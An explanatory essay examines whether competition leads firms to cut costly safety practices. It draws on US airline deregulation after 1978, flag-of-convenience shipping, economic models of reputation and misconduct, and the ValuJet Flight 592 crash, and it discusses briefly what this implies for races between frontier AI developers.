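# Does competition erode costly safety practices? Evidence from industry and what it implies for frontier AI

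## What the question means and how it can be tested

Making a product safe often requires extra spending or time, such as higher wages for better-trained staff or another month of testing. Economists and regulators have argued for decades over whether competition leads firms to cut such precautions. The argument now extends to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, but most of the evidence comes from older industries and at first sight seems mixed. *Fear of Flying* (Rose, 1991) showed that airline accident rates kept falling along their earlier trend after the United States Congress voted in 1978 to end government control of air fares and routes. Shipowners, meanwhile, moved to flags of convenience, which are registries that accept foreign owners with no real link to the country and do little to check ships against international standards.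 *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020) calculates that these flags' share of the world's container-ship tonnage rose from 19.6% in 1980 to 82.3% in 2019.

The airline and shipping figures conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measure different things. The airline figure counts accidents, while the shipping figure counts registrations, which affect how closely ships are inspected. American airlines also kept the same safety regulator throughout, while shipowners can choose theirs.

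### Practices and outcomes

A safety practice is anything a firm does to lower the risk of harm, and it is costly if it takes money or time or makes the product perform worse. An airline spends money when it trains its pilots beyond the legal minimum. A carmaker loses time when it holds back a model for more crash tests, and if it then adds steel to the doors, the car uses more fuel. The definition excludes free precautions because a firm gains no edge over its rivals by dropping them.

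Safety practices (maintenance hours, weeks of testing) and outcomes (accidents, deaths) can change separately, so a study of one can mislead about the other. A fall in safety spending, for example, does not by itself show that safety fell. Rose describes work by the economist Mark Kennet on the maintenance histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After 1978 the engines went longer between visits to the workshop, but the chance of an engine shutting down did not change. The airlines may have been overhauling engines too often, or Kennet may have missed a small rise in shutdowns because he studied only 42 engines.

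The opposite mistake is to look only at accidents, and too early. Moses and Savage (1988), in *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*, a summary of a conference of economists, officials and industry figures, described what some critics of deregulation called the safety buffer. These critics argued that airlines had for years done more than the law required, and so had built up a stock of experienced crews and well-kept aircraft. An airline could rely on that stock for a while before any crashes occurred. Moses and Savage thought the argument had some logic but that nobody had the data to test it. Its proponents must also say how long the buffer lasts, because otherwise any run of safe years is compatible with it.

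### Three kinds of competitive pressure

Competitive pressure is how much a firm stands to lose to rivals if its price is higher, its product worse or its launch later. Debates about safety tend to conflate three situations that work differently.

The most familiar form of competition is on price. A trucking firm that matches a competitor's lower quote for the same load has to make up the lost revenue. Critics of deregulation expected firms to do this by spending less on training and maintenance and by keeping old vehicles on the road. This pressure affects financially healthy firms as well as weak ones, and it lasts as long as customers compare prices.

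A firm close to bankruptcy has more reason to cut safety. Skipping an overhaul saves cash the firm needs to survive the month, while any crash may come after it would have gone under anyway, and its owners have little left to lose. Price competition can bring a firm to this point, but so can a recession or bad management. Some American airlines lost money even under price control because, as Moses and Savage point out, the government set fare increases by the industry's average performance and guaranteed nothing to any particular carrier. So proof that firms short of money cut safety would not show that competition is responsible without further evidence that competition left more firms short of money.

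In a race to be first, time is scarce. The firm that launches early may take the customers, and its rivals may never win them back. A rich company in such a race can have ample money for testing but too little time to do it. Price controls would not slow the race.

Price control does not abolish competition either. Before 1978, American airlines could not undercut one another's fares, so they competed by replacing aircraft early and by flying more often than their passenger numbers justified. Deregulation in 1978 mainly changed how they competed.

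### Deregulation of what?

Economic deregulation removes government control over prices, routes and the entry of new firms. Safety regulation uses rules, inspections and penalties to prevent accidents and defects. A government can drop its economic controls and keep its safety rules, as the United States did in aviation.

Navasarkian (2022) recounts in *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector* that a single 1938 law gave the federal government authority over fares, routes and safety standards, and that President Roosevelt split the responsible body into two agencies two years later. By 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board held the economic powers and the Federal Aviation Administration the safety powers. In the *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978*, Congress asked the Board both to place "maximum reliance on competitive market forces" and to treat safety as "the highest priority in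 air commerce". Congress also specified that deregulation should bring "no diminution" of the existing standard of safety, and required a yearly report on accidents, incidents and rule violations.

The first of those reports was the Federal Aviation Administration's *The Effect of the Airline Deregulation Act* (1980). Expecting small commuter airlines to grow fast, the agency had rewritten their safety rules in just over 13 months. It had also doubled the share of its field inspectors' time spent on commuter and air-taxi operators, from about 25% to about 50%, somewhat to the detriment of its other safety programs. Similarly, Congress loosened economic control of trucking in 1980, and a federal program later paid for almost ten times as many roadside inspections.

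Comparing the years before and after 1978 therefore tests the effect of price competition under a safety regulator that was also increasing its scrutiny. If accidents did not rise, that could mean either that competition did no harm or that inspectors prevented the harm it would have caused.

### Hidden quality and external harm

Customers can sometimes keep a firm careful by taking their business elsewhere, but not when safety is a hidden quality, one that buyers cannot judge when they buy and often cannot judge afterwards. A diner cannot tell whether a restaurant keeps its chicken cold enough, and someone who falls ill two days later may never know which meal was to blame. Air travelers notice crowding and bad schedules, but Rose points out that they have difficulty observing safety when they choose a flight. This gives some reason to suspect that airlines supply less safety than informed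 passengers would demand. Passengers learn little even from a crash, because well-run airlines also carry some risk, so one accident is weak evidence that an airline has become careless.

External harm is damage that falls on people other than the firm and its customers, and that the firm does not pay for. Suppose a courier speeds through a residential street. The customer gets the parcel early, but a child crossing the road bears the risk. Better information would not solve this, because a customer who knew how fast the courier drove might still prefer the early parcel. Crashes between trucks and cars pose the same problem when the people in the car are not the trucking firm's customers. Vuillemey notes that victims of external harm have no contract with the firm and so cannot protect themselves through its terms.

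### Why the evidence is hard to read

Serious accidents are rare. IATA (2026), the global airline trade association, counted one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. An airline that makes 500,000 flights a year at a true risk of one fatal crash per 5 million flights should expect 500,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.1 crashes a year, or one a decade. If it cut maintenance so badly that the risk doubled, it should expect 0.2 crashes a year. If crashes happen independently, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−0.1*t*) at the original risk and e^(−0.2*t*) at the doubled risk.

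| Years observed | Chance of no crash at the original risk | Chance of no crash at the doubled risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% |
| 5 | 61% | 37% |
| 10 | 37% | 14% |
| 15 | 22% | 5% |

After five years, the dangerous airline has a better than one-in-three chance of having had no crashes. An observer would need about 15 years without a crash to rule out the doubled risk at the usual 95% standard. An airline that cut nothing can just as easily look dangerous. It has a 39% chance of at least one crash in five years, and a single crash in that time would make its measured rate twice the true one.

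Pooling firms makes a rise in risk easier to detect, but only if enough of them have become riskier. Ten such airlines watched for ten years should have 10 crashes in total at the original risk and 20 at the doubled risk, and a statistical test would usually catch the difference. But if only two of the ten had cut back on safety and doubled their risk, the expected total would be 12, which is too close to 10 for a test to distinguish reliably. Rose similarly criticizes the early studies of airline profits and accidents for covering few carriers over short periods, which makes their failure to find a link poor evidence that none exists.

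Rare harms can be measured with enough exposure. Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to drive millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. By March 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven over 220 million miles, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers had on the same routes (Quartz, 2026). The comparison covers only urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance, and measuring deaths alone would take more miles because they are rarer than serious injuries.

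Researchers who lack that much exposure often count milder events, which are more common but have to be reported by somebody. In the 1980s, American pilots were guaranteed immunity for only their first at-fault incident in any five years, which discouraged reports of near-collisions. Damage thresholds set in dollars also distort counts as prices rise. For many years truckers had to report any accident with at least $2,000 of damage, so inflation meant that ever smaller accidents had to be reported. IATA has the same problem with a $1 million damage threshold that it has not adjusted since 2005. In both cases the raw count makes the safety trend look worse than it is.

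Deaths are harder to miscount, but they vary widely from year to year. In 1979 accident rates at the scheduled American airlines were close to those of previous years, but the fatality rate rose because two wide-bodied jets crashed. Worldwide, 12 people died in air travel in 2017 and 473 in 2018. Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor who studies air safety, advised in MIT News that people judge the trend a decade at a time.

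The long-term fall in the risk of flying can hide harm from competition. In a later article, MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, Barnett put the fall in a passenger's risk of death at about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. Suppose that competition made flying 40% more dangerous than it would otherwise have been, over a decade in which better aircraft and air traffic control halved the risk. The accident rate would still fall by 30% (0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7), so a comparison with the earlier level would miss the harm. The right comparison is with the earlier trend. Rose therefore fitted a trend to the years 1955 to 1977 and checked later accidents against it. This assumes that the old trend would have continued if Congress had done nothing. Other things also happened in those years, including the government's dismissal of striking air traffic controllers in 1981.

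Comparing firms with one another avoids the problem of the trend, but firms that face more rivals or thinner profits also differ in other ways. Commuter airlines, for example, have more accidents than large jet carriers. They may invest less in safety, but they also fly smaller propeller aircraft into airports with fewer navigational aids. If those are the cause, stricter rules on the airlines' conduct would achieve little. A better design follows the same firm through good times and bad. Vuillemey did something similar with shipping companies that had just lost a ship at sea, which strains a firm's finances more or less at random, and found that they became more likely to re-register their other ships in the next three months.

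Most of the evidence people know comes from famous disasters, which are a selected sample. Rose reproduces Barnett's count of front-page stories in *The New York Times* over a year in 1988 and 1989, which found 138.2 stories per 1,000 deaths in commercial jets, against 0.08 for cars and 0.02 for cancer. Nobody keeps a comparable record of hurried firms whose products worked or unhurried firms whose products failed, and without both a reader cannot tell whether haste raised the risk. Official investigations also have gaps. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the accident reports due for 2019 to 2023 in line with their obligations, and 19% in Africa. A good investigation can trace how a particular decision about money or time led to a particular failure, in detail that accident rates don't provide, but it can't show how often such decisions lead to failure.

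## Three views of what competition does to safety

Accident records are hard to interpret, so the debate also relies on theories of how firms behave. Some writers think competition weakens safety practices. Others think markets reward careful firms, and a third group thinks the result depends on what customers can see and what the law makes firms pay for.

### Competition erodes safety

Critics of airline deregulation often blamed greed. *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*, by McKenzie and Shughart, reported the critics' complaint that "airline moguls" cared only about profit. The critics' argument is stronger if it doesn't assume greed, because it then also applies to firms whose owners would like to be careful.

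In a race to the bottom, each firm lowers its safety standard because others have, and all end up with lower standards than any of them wanted. It starts when one firm drops a costly safety practice that customers cannot see and lowers its price. Customers notice only the lower price, so they start to switch. The firms that kept the practice can match the lower price and earn less on every sale, or hold their price and lose business. If their profits were already thin, they cannot do either for long, and they must drop the practice too or close.

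*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer 2004) gives a version in which the firms need not be close to failure. Shleifer assumes that business owners value ethical conduct but treat it as a normal good, meaning something people buy more of as their income rises. Suppose a shoe manufacturer refuses to employ children. When competitors hire children and cut their prices, the manufacturer's income falls, and it will then give up less income to avoid child labor.

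None of Shleifer's five examples (child labor, corruption, executive pay, manipulated earnings and commercial activities at universities) concerns accidents. His reasoning applies to safety too if dropping a precaution lowers costs, but the saving may be temporary. An airline that neglects its engines, for example, may later face the costs of a crash.

Advocates of re-regulating the airlines made a similar argument in the 1980s. Frederick Thayer wrote in 1986 that competition after deregulation "forces many if not all companies to cheat and cut corners" (quoted in Rose, *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, 1987). *Let's Reregulate the Deregulated Airlines*, in the Los Angeles Times, called for new controls and gave a less obvious example of a safety cut. Airlines with too few ground staff to move bags between connecting flights in time encouraged passengers to carry heavy luggage on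 board, where it could kill someone in severe turbulence. A reader who agreed with Thayer replied in *Government Regulation* (1986), a letter to the same newspaper, that managers were not "bad guys" but were hired and paid to maximize profit, and so often felt compelled to use every option that would do so.

John Nance, an airline pilot and attorney, made the case in his book *Blind Trust*. *Crashing for Dollars?*, a hostile review in *Reason* by another airline pilot, John Doherty, summarizes Nance's argument that safety costs money and that airlines under price control did not have to worry much about costs. In Nance's account, deregulation then pushed fares so low that airlines could no longer resist saving money on safety.

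Shleifer doubts the usual remedies. Public opinion may eventually turn against child labor, but in the short run people want cheaper shoes, and a subcontractor who refuses to hire children will fail before tastes change. Protests can move a company like Nike, which earns extra profit from its brand, but rarely a company with no profit to spare. Governments can ban a practice, but Shleifer expects bans to fail often against cost-cutting competition, especially where enforcement is weak.

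Even so, Shleifer is optimistic, because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct, partly by funding better enforcement. If the same holds for safety, competition could weaken precautions over a few years but still leave people safer after several decades.

### Markets protect safety

The opposite idea, that trade makes people more trustworthy, was already familiar in the eighteenth century. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) write that Hume and Montesquieu, among others, thought markets created trust between people who had no other ties.

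Defenders of airline deregulation argued that the market penalizes unsafe airlines. Doherty wrote in *Reason* that passengers want safe travel more than almost anything else, so an airline with a reputation for being unsafe cannot survive. McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, added that insurers have a reason to watch each airline's record because they lose money if their premiums do not cover the risk. Saving on maintenance could therefore raise an airline's total costs. Rose argues that pilots and flight attendants are also likely to resist cuts or demand higher pay for the added danger, since they spend far more time in the air than any passenger. Economists use the term market discipline for such penalties, which include losing customers, share value or insurance cover.

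Market discipline works only if people outside a firm can tell when it has become less safe. Rose notes that customers, insurers and employees may all know less about a firm's safety than the firm does. Moses and Savage (1990) also observe in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* that insurers usually set premiums by the record of the whole industry. If so, a careless airline passes much of the cost of its carelessness on to its competitors.

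Defenders of markets must therefore explain why a firm that could cheat its customers today would choose not to. Klein and Leffler (1981) offered an explanation in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They assumed that managers care only about wealth and that no court enforces promises about quality. In their model, customers cannot judge quality before they buy, but if a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period and never buy from it again.

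Even this threat fails if competition pushes the price down to the cost of careful production. An honest firm then earns no extra profit, so it has nothing to lose by cheating. Customers expect this and will pay only for the lowest quality. A higher price can solve the problem, because a firm caught cheating then loses future profits.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large that profit has to be. Let *g* be what the firm saves on each sale by cheating, *r* the interest rate per period, and *d* the chance that customers discover the cheating in any one period. The firm stays honest if its extra profit per sale, *m*, satisfies

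*m* ≥ (*r* / *d*) × *g*

Suppose a product costs $100 to make carefully and $80 to make carelessly, and the interest rate is 5%. If customers always find out after one period, a price of $101 is enough to keep the firm careful. Cheating would earn it $21 once, while staying careful would earn it $1 every period starting now, which is also worth $21 today. Detection is rarely so certain, and Shapiro uses a safety feature as his example of a quality that stays hard to detect even after purchase. The table shows how fast the necessary price rises as detection becomes less likely. In the last column, a legal minimum standard raises the cost of careless production to $90.

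| Chance of discovery per period | Price that keeps the firm honest, no standard | Same price with the minimum standard |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $101 | $100.50 |
| 10% | $110 | $105 |
| 1% | $200 | $150 |

In this theory, undercutting fails because customers who know that honest firms need to charge $101 will take a price of $100 as a sign that the seller intends to cheat. New firms still enter to share the profit, but according to Klein and Leffler, they compete by spending on things that become worthless if they lose their good name, such as a logo or advertising. This spending works like collateral, and it absorbs the extra profit until firms earn only a normal return. In Shapiro's model, newcomers sell careful work at the price of careless work until they have proved themselves, then recover the loss from the premium they can charge. So in theory, reputation can protect quality without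 a regulator, even in a market that anyone may enter.

Safety is most vulnerable in the case shown in the bottom row of the table. An airline that has doubled its crash risk can fly for years without a crash, so unless inspectors or insurers expose the added risk, the chance of discovery in any one period is small and the necessary premium is huge. Klein and Leffler accept that the premium may exceed what the higher quality is worth to customers, in which case no firm supplies that quality.

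They also show that the mechanism depends on the prospect of future sales. If customers and the firm both know which period will be its last, no premium can keep it honest in that period, because it has no later sales to lose. Since customers expect it to cheat then, it has no reason to protect its reputation in the period before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first period. Reputation can survive if nobody knows the end date, but customers may know less than the owners about how close a firm is to closing. Panzar and Savage (2011), in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality Products?*, point out that no firm cheats at the equilibrium prices in the original models. When they added random jumps in cost, some firms with good reputations cheated when their costs were unusually high.

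### Market design decides

The minimum standard in the table makes reputation work better by reducing what a firm can gain from cheating. Some writers go further and say that competition has no fixed effect on safety, because it makes firms try harder at whatever customers reward and the rules allow.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, reach this position in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* by asking why drug makers do not race to the bottom on safety. They argue that companies racing to launch a product have a reason to spend less on safety, and drug makers also gain from reaching the market early. The most plausible explanation, they think, is that established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. Regulation, industry self-regulation, liability law and customers together raise the "bottom" to a level that most people accept.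 The paper does not test this explanation. Askell and colleagues allow that firms may sometimes do better by staying close behind the leader than by trying to win, which would also weaken a race.

Askell and colleagues compare a race to the bottom with a price war. In both, each firm does what is best for itself, and all the firms end up worse off than if they had all held back. But customers gain from a price war, whereas a race to the bottom on safety can harm customers and bystanders. Askell and colleagues therefore want firms to cooperate on safety and continue to compete on research.

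Moses and Savage express a similar idea for aviation as *S* = *f*(*E*, *B*, *C*), where safety (*S*) depends on the economic incentives facing airlines (*E*), on standards, inspections and penalties (*B*), and on airports and air traffic control (*C*). Deregulation changes *E*. If safety falls because the government failed to hire enough inspectors or controllers for the new conditions, they blame the government, not deregulation. They also argue that some fall in safety could leave people better off. Price control may have forced airlines to offer more safety than some passengers wanted to pay for, and those passengers might prefer a slightly riskier flight at a much lower fare. This argument does not cover people on the ground, who bear the risk without getting the lower fare.

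Whether more rivals lead to more misconduct can also depend on how firms respond. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) models firms that can raise profits through misconduct, such as selling people financial products they do not need. Firms weigh the extra profit against their conscience and the expected penalty. If a new competitor takes some of a firm's customers and prices stay the same, all three shrink in proportion, so misconduct does not change.

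More competition usually changes prices. In what Thanassoulis calls a mass market, where many customers see little difference between sellers, firms cut prices to win customers back. They then earn less per sale and have less to lose if caught, so misconduct increases. In a niche market, firms raise prices for the loyal customers who remain, so they have more to lose on each sale and behave better. These results hold for misconduct that people weigh up calmly. Where the act itself provokes an emotional reaction, as Thanassoulis expects money laundering to do, markets with many small firms stay free of misconduct because no firm can earn enough to outweigh the discomfort. The model is about finance and would apply to safety only where penalties grow with a firm's profits.

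### When a safety practice pays for itself

A simple condition shows where these writers disagree. A safety practice pays for itself when

*w* + *s*·*h* ≥ *c*

Here *c* is the practice's cost per unit sold, *w* is the extra price buyers pay for it, and *h* is the average harm it prevents per unit. The share of that harm the firm would have borne, for example through lawsuits or higher insurance premiums, is *s*.

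Suppose a safety practice costs a firm $10 per unit and avoids $30 of harm. Buyers pay $2 more for it, and the firm would bear 20% of the harm. The practice brings the firm 2 + 0.2 × 30 = $8, so the firm would lose $2 per unit by adopting it, although society would gain $20. If a liability law raises the firm's share of the harm to 50%, the practice brings in 2 + 0.5 × 30 = $17 and becomes profitable.

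The $8 case illustrates Shleifer's argument that whether a firm can afford the practice depends on whether it is sheltered from competition. Suppose price controls leave each firm a profit of $5 per unit without the practice. A conscientious owner can keep the practice, give up $2 and still earn $3. Under price competition, the price falls until careless firms only just cover their costs, so a careful firm loses $2 per unit.

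In the $17 case, competition has the opposite effect. The price settles where careful firms cover their costs, so a firm that drops the practice loses $7 per unit. A firm sheltered from competition could afford to stay careless out of laziness, but a firm under price competition could not, provided it has to pay for its accidents while it is still in business.

In a race to launch, a safety practice that delays the product also costs the firm sales. If the firm loses another $8 per unit to a faster rival, *c* rises to $18, and the practice no longer pays even under the stricter law. A rule that is strong enough when firms compete on price may therefore be too weak when they compete on speed.

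### Where the views part

Nobody can measure *w*, *s* and *h* precisely, but the three views imply different outcomes in real industries. If competition erodes safety, accidents should rise above their earlier trend after a market opens, at least once any safety buffer has run out. Defenders of markets expect no such rise. Moses and Savage would first ask whether inspection kept pace.

A rise in accidents could also come mainly from firms that were short of money. Owners close to insolvency have little left to lose, although Rose points out that competitors often buy failing airlines, and a crash would lower the price. If only firms in financial trouble cut safety, healthy firms could compete hard without much danger, and regulators would do best to watch the weak ones.

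The case for markets depends heavily on whether buyers can tell how safe a product is and want to pay for safety. Buyers might be able to tell and still prefer the cheaper product, or even a supplier who breaks the rules for them. Publishing safety ratings would help where buyers care about safety but cannot judge it, and would do little elsewhere.

A rule that makes every firm follow a safety practice prevents any of them from undercutting the others by dropping it. But if some firms can escape the rule by moving abroad or choosing a lenient inspector, the firms that obey are in the same position as the careful firm that loses $2 on every unit.

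A race to launch matters more when firms gain more from being first. Askell and colleagues concede that being first is sometimes worth little, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. When being first does bring a lasting lead, a firm stands to lose more from each week it spends testing.

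## US airlines after 1978: the overall record and the crashes at low-cost and regional carriers

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 deregulated fares, routes and entry but relaxed no safety rules. McKenzie and Shughart pointed out that any harm to safety therefore had to be indirect. More flights might crowd the airports, or airlines competing on fares might stop taking safety measures beyond those the law required.

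The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had many more airlines to supervise. Savage's review of the first two decades, *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (1999), reports that the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The agency later admitted that it had been too busy certifying new airlines to do most of its routine inspections. So although commuter airlines got stricter rules and more attention after 1978, supervision of the industry as a whole declined until about 1984. This makes it harder to credit FAA inspectors with preventing any harm competition might have caused in those years.

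### The national accident record

Accident rates after 1978 stayed close to the trend Rose fitted to 1955–1977. In the first version of this comparison, from 1987, Rose found about 30% fewer accidents a year than the trend predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant after allowing for the number of flights. In the 1991 update, rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, but Rose thought four years were too few to tell a real change from chance. McKenzie and Shughart had expected deregulation to increase deaths, but found no detectable effect on passenger deaths between 1972 and 1986.

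Savage, with data up to 1996, instead drew the trend from 1960 to 1978 and found that accidents per departure were well above it by the mid-1990s. The rate had fallen by 8.2% a year in the 1970s, but it fell by only 2.1% a year in the 1980s and then stopped falling. The starting year probably matters, because the rate fell by only 0.4% a year in the 1950s, so a trend that begins in 1955 is flatter and easier for later years to match. Savage also repeated Rose's test with the newer data and, like Rose, found no break in 1978.

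Savage doubts that deregulation stalled the improvement in safety, because jets and modern air traffic control had produced the earlier gains and nothing comparable arrived after 1980. The same Boeing 727s and DC-9s still made up much of the fleet. Deregulation would be to blame only if it had stopped airlines from buying safer aircraft, and Savage thinks cheap fuel would have kept the old jets flying anyway.

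Passengers' risk of dying continued to fall. Barnett and Higgins, in a 1989 study that Rose reviews, put it at 1 in 2.5 million per domestic jet flight from 1971 to 1978 and 1 in 7.4 million from 1979 to 1986. The death rate fell while the accident rate leveled off partly because passengers became more likely to survive an accident. According to Savage, the average accident killed 80% of the passengers aboard in the 1950s and less than 40% by the mid-1990s.

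The causes of accidents give a more direct test of whether airlines cut corners. Skimping on maintenance should lead to more equipment failures, and hiring less experienced pilots should lead to more pilot error. Oster and Zorn sorted accidents by the event that started each one and compared the 1970s with 1979 to 1985. At the established airlines, accidents per departure fell by 54% overall, by 71% for accidents that began with an equipment failure, and by at least 54% for those that began with pilot error. This agrees with Kennet's finding that jet engines went longer between overhauls after 1978 without shutting down more often.

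Many pilots had a different impression. In a 1986 survey by their union, half said that deregulation had greatly affected safety, and about half said that their airline had put off maintenance on too many aircraft components. One in ten said that managers frequently pressed them to break the rules by flying with faulty equipment, and another 40% said this happened sometimes. Savage, who reports the survey, notes that the union was not an unbiased source. But the pilots' reports could be consistent with Oster and Zorn's accident counts, because if the airlines had a safety margin, their practices could have worsened without causing more accidents.

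Deregulation also led airlines to route more passengers through hubs, and the share of trips with a change of plane rose from 27.3% in 1978 to 32.8% in 1990. Each change adds a little risk, since most of the danger lies in takeoff and landing. The accident rate fell 54% between the decades before and after deregulation, and Rose calculates that the extra changes make this a 52% fall per trip.

Lower fares drew people out of their cars. Savage estimates that this saved 200 to 300 lives a year on the roads, while deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra deaths a year in the air. Earlier researchers had put the saving at about 1,700 lives, which Rose found implausible because former drivers would then have to account for most of the growth in air travel. Even the lower figure is a strong argument for cheap flights, but it isn't evidence about whether airlines kept up their precautions.

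### Why studies of new airlines disagree

Large airlines that existed before 1978 operated most of the flights in the national figures. Barnett and Higgins looked separately at 19 jet airlines that started up afterward. A passenger's risk of death per flight was 1 in 870,000 on these new airlines, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on the established ones. Given the overall risk of 1 in 7.4 million, these figures imply that the new airlines carried about 5% of the passengers and accounted for about 40% of the deaths.

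That ratio comes from three crashes. Sixteen of the 19 new airlines had no passenger deaths, and the other three had one fatal accident each. Studies that counted all accidents, most of which kill nobody, generally found new airlines no worse than established ones. Evans estimated that, other things equal, new airlines had an accident rate 44% that of established airlines, perhaps because the FAA was watching newly certified airlines more closely.

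| Measure and period | Study | New airlines | Established airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents per million departures, 1979–85 | Oster and Zorn | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Accidents begun by pilot error, per million departures, 1979–85 | Oster and Zorn | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, 1991–95 | Savage | 7.59 | 5.05 |
| Near midair collisions per 100,000 departures, 1991–95 | Savage | 1.70 | 0.99 |
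| Pilot deviations per 100,000 departures, 1991–95 | Savage | 1.48 | 2.46 |

The researchers also disagreed about which airlines were new. World Airways had flown charters for years before it entered scheduled service, yet most studies counted it as new. It had two accidents from 1981 to 1985, on so few flights that its rate was more than 51 per million departures. The next highest rate among 35 large airlines was 12.5. Kanafani and Keeler classed Southwest as new and Pacific Southwest as established, although both had previously flown within a single state. There were so few crashes that moving one airline between groups can change the result.

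Some of the disagreement may arise because an airline's inexperience affects fatal accidents more than minor ones. If so, a study of all accidents would tend to miss the main danger of a new airline. Rose found that airlines with more years of operation had fewer fatal accidents and fewer reported incidents, but that experience made little difference to the total number of accidents. The higher rate of pilot error fits this explanation, since a young company's pilots may be new to their aircraft or rank.

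Savage's figures for the early 1990s cover many more events and still show that new airlines had a 50% higher rate of accidents and incidents. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the same tendency among jet airlines less than five years old. The effect on the national total was small because the new airlines made only about 2% of departures. Savage estimated 1.3 additional deaths a year by multiplying their 145,000 annual flights by the industry average of 17.7 deaths per million departures and by the extra 50%.

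Deregulation therefore seems to have let in some riskier airlines while flying overall grew safer. Inexperience explains these airlines' higher risk about as well as cost-cutting does. Kanafani and Keeler found weak evidence that new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance than established ones.

### Commuter airlines

When the government stopped requiring jet service to small towns, commuter airlines with propeller aircraft took over many of the routes. From 1979 to 1985, 1.27 passengers died per million who boarded a commuter flight, compared with 0.38 at the largest jet airlines. Oster and Zorn thought this comparison overstated the danger because the 20 largest commuter airlines, which usually replaced the jets, had a rate of 0.67. These airlines also flew more directly, so a trip took an average of 1.30 takeoffs, down from 1.59 on the jets.

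| Way of making the trip | Deaths per million passenger trips |
|---|---|
| Jet, with its extra stops | 0.38 × 1.59 = 0.60 |
| Large commuter airline | 0.67 × 1.30 = 0.87 |
| Car | 1.9 to 2.3 |

A passenger who had to switch from a jet to a commuter airline faced about 45% more risk. But flights on these routes became more than twice as frequent, and some of the new passengers would otherwise have driven.

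The commuter airlines meanwhile became much safer. The FAA's new rules for them tightened the requirements for pilot qualifications, crew training and maintenance, and included their first list of minimum equipment. The airlines' passenger death rate then fell by more than half from 1970–78 to 1979–85. Most of the fall came in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, the kinds such rules address. Rose treats this as good evidence that the rules worked.

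Savage attributes most of the improvement in commuter airline safety to better aircraft. In 1978 nearly three-quarters of the commuter fleet had piston engines, and by 1994 nearly three-quarters were turboprops, which are larger and more reliable. Airlines bought them because traffic was growing, partly as a result of deregulation. The effects of the new rules and the new aircraft are hard to separate because they arrived together.

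One group of commuter airlines had a good safety record before either change had gone far. Allegheny, a jet airline, had handed some of its less busy routes to these companies, which flew as part of its system. From 1970 to 1980 they matched the safety record of the jets, while commuter airlines in general did much worse. Rose doubts that easier routes and better aircraft explain the whole difference. If Rose is right, much of the danger on other commuter airlines came from how their managers ran them, and tighter rules could reduce it.

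### ValuJet Flight 592

On May 11, 1996, a DC-9 operated by the low-fare airline ValuJet caught fire soon after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes independently of the FAA, traced the fire to the cargo hold. The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain, ValuJet Airlines Flight 592* (1997) describes in unusual detail how commercial decisions led to the fire.

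ValuJet began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft. It had 22 by the end of 1994 and 52 at the time of the crash. Its own workshops could do only light maintenance, so it relied on 21 contractors, three of which did the heavy work. One of the three, SabreTech in Miami, was preparing newly acquired MD-80s for ValuJet in the spring of 1996.

Part of the job was to replace old oxygen generators, the canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks. The chemical reaction that produces the oxygen can heat a generator's case to 500 °F. The work card required a safety cap on every unused generator that mechanics removed, but SabreTech had no caps, and under the contract ValuJet was apparently supposed to supply them. Mechanics signed the cards without fitting caps. Most of the generators got green "repairable" tags and went into cardboard boxes, which ended up on the floor of the shipping area.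 When a potential customer was due to inspect the building, a manager ordered the floor cleared. A clerk then sent five boxes to ValuJet with a shipping ticket that described the canisters as empty. ValuJet had no authority to carry hazardous materials, but its staff loaded the boxes onto Flight 592.

SabreTech was under pressure to finish the MD-80s. It owed ValuJet $2,500 for each day it returned an aircraft late, and it had ordered maintenance staff to work seven days a week until the job was done. One mechanic described 12-hour shifts. Three-quarters of those who worked on the aircraft were temporary workers from outside firms. Of these, 35.5% held a mechanic's license, compared with 65.5% of SabreTech's own employees on the job. The NTSB recorded these conditions but did not name the penalty, the shifts or the temporary labor as a cause.

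The Board did name ValuJet's failure to supervise its contractors. It held that airlines could safely contract out maintenance, but had to oversee it as closely as their own. ValuJet had three technical representatives at SabreTech, whose duties included keeping the work on schedule, and it provided little quality control on site. The airline had therefore avoided the expense of a heavy-maintenance base without paying for the supervision that contracting out required. Alaska Airlines, the subject of the next case, already had a work card with instructions for mechanics to discharge every old generator before disposal.

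After a cargo fire on an American Airlines jet in 1988, the NTSB urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in holds like Flight 592's. The FAA dropped the idea in 1993 because the equipment would cost the industry more than $350 million and failed its cost-benefit test. The NTSB concluded that Flight 592 would probably not have crashed with that equipment. Competition between airlines does not explain the FAA's decision, since a federal rule would have applied to all of them.

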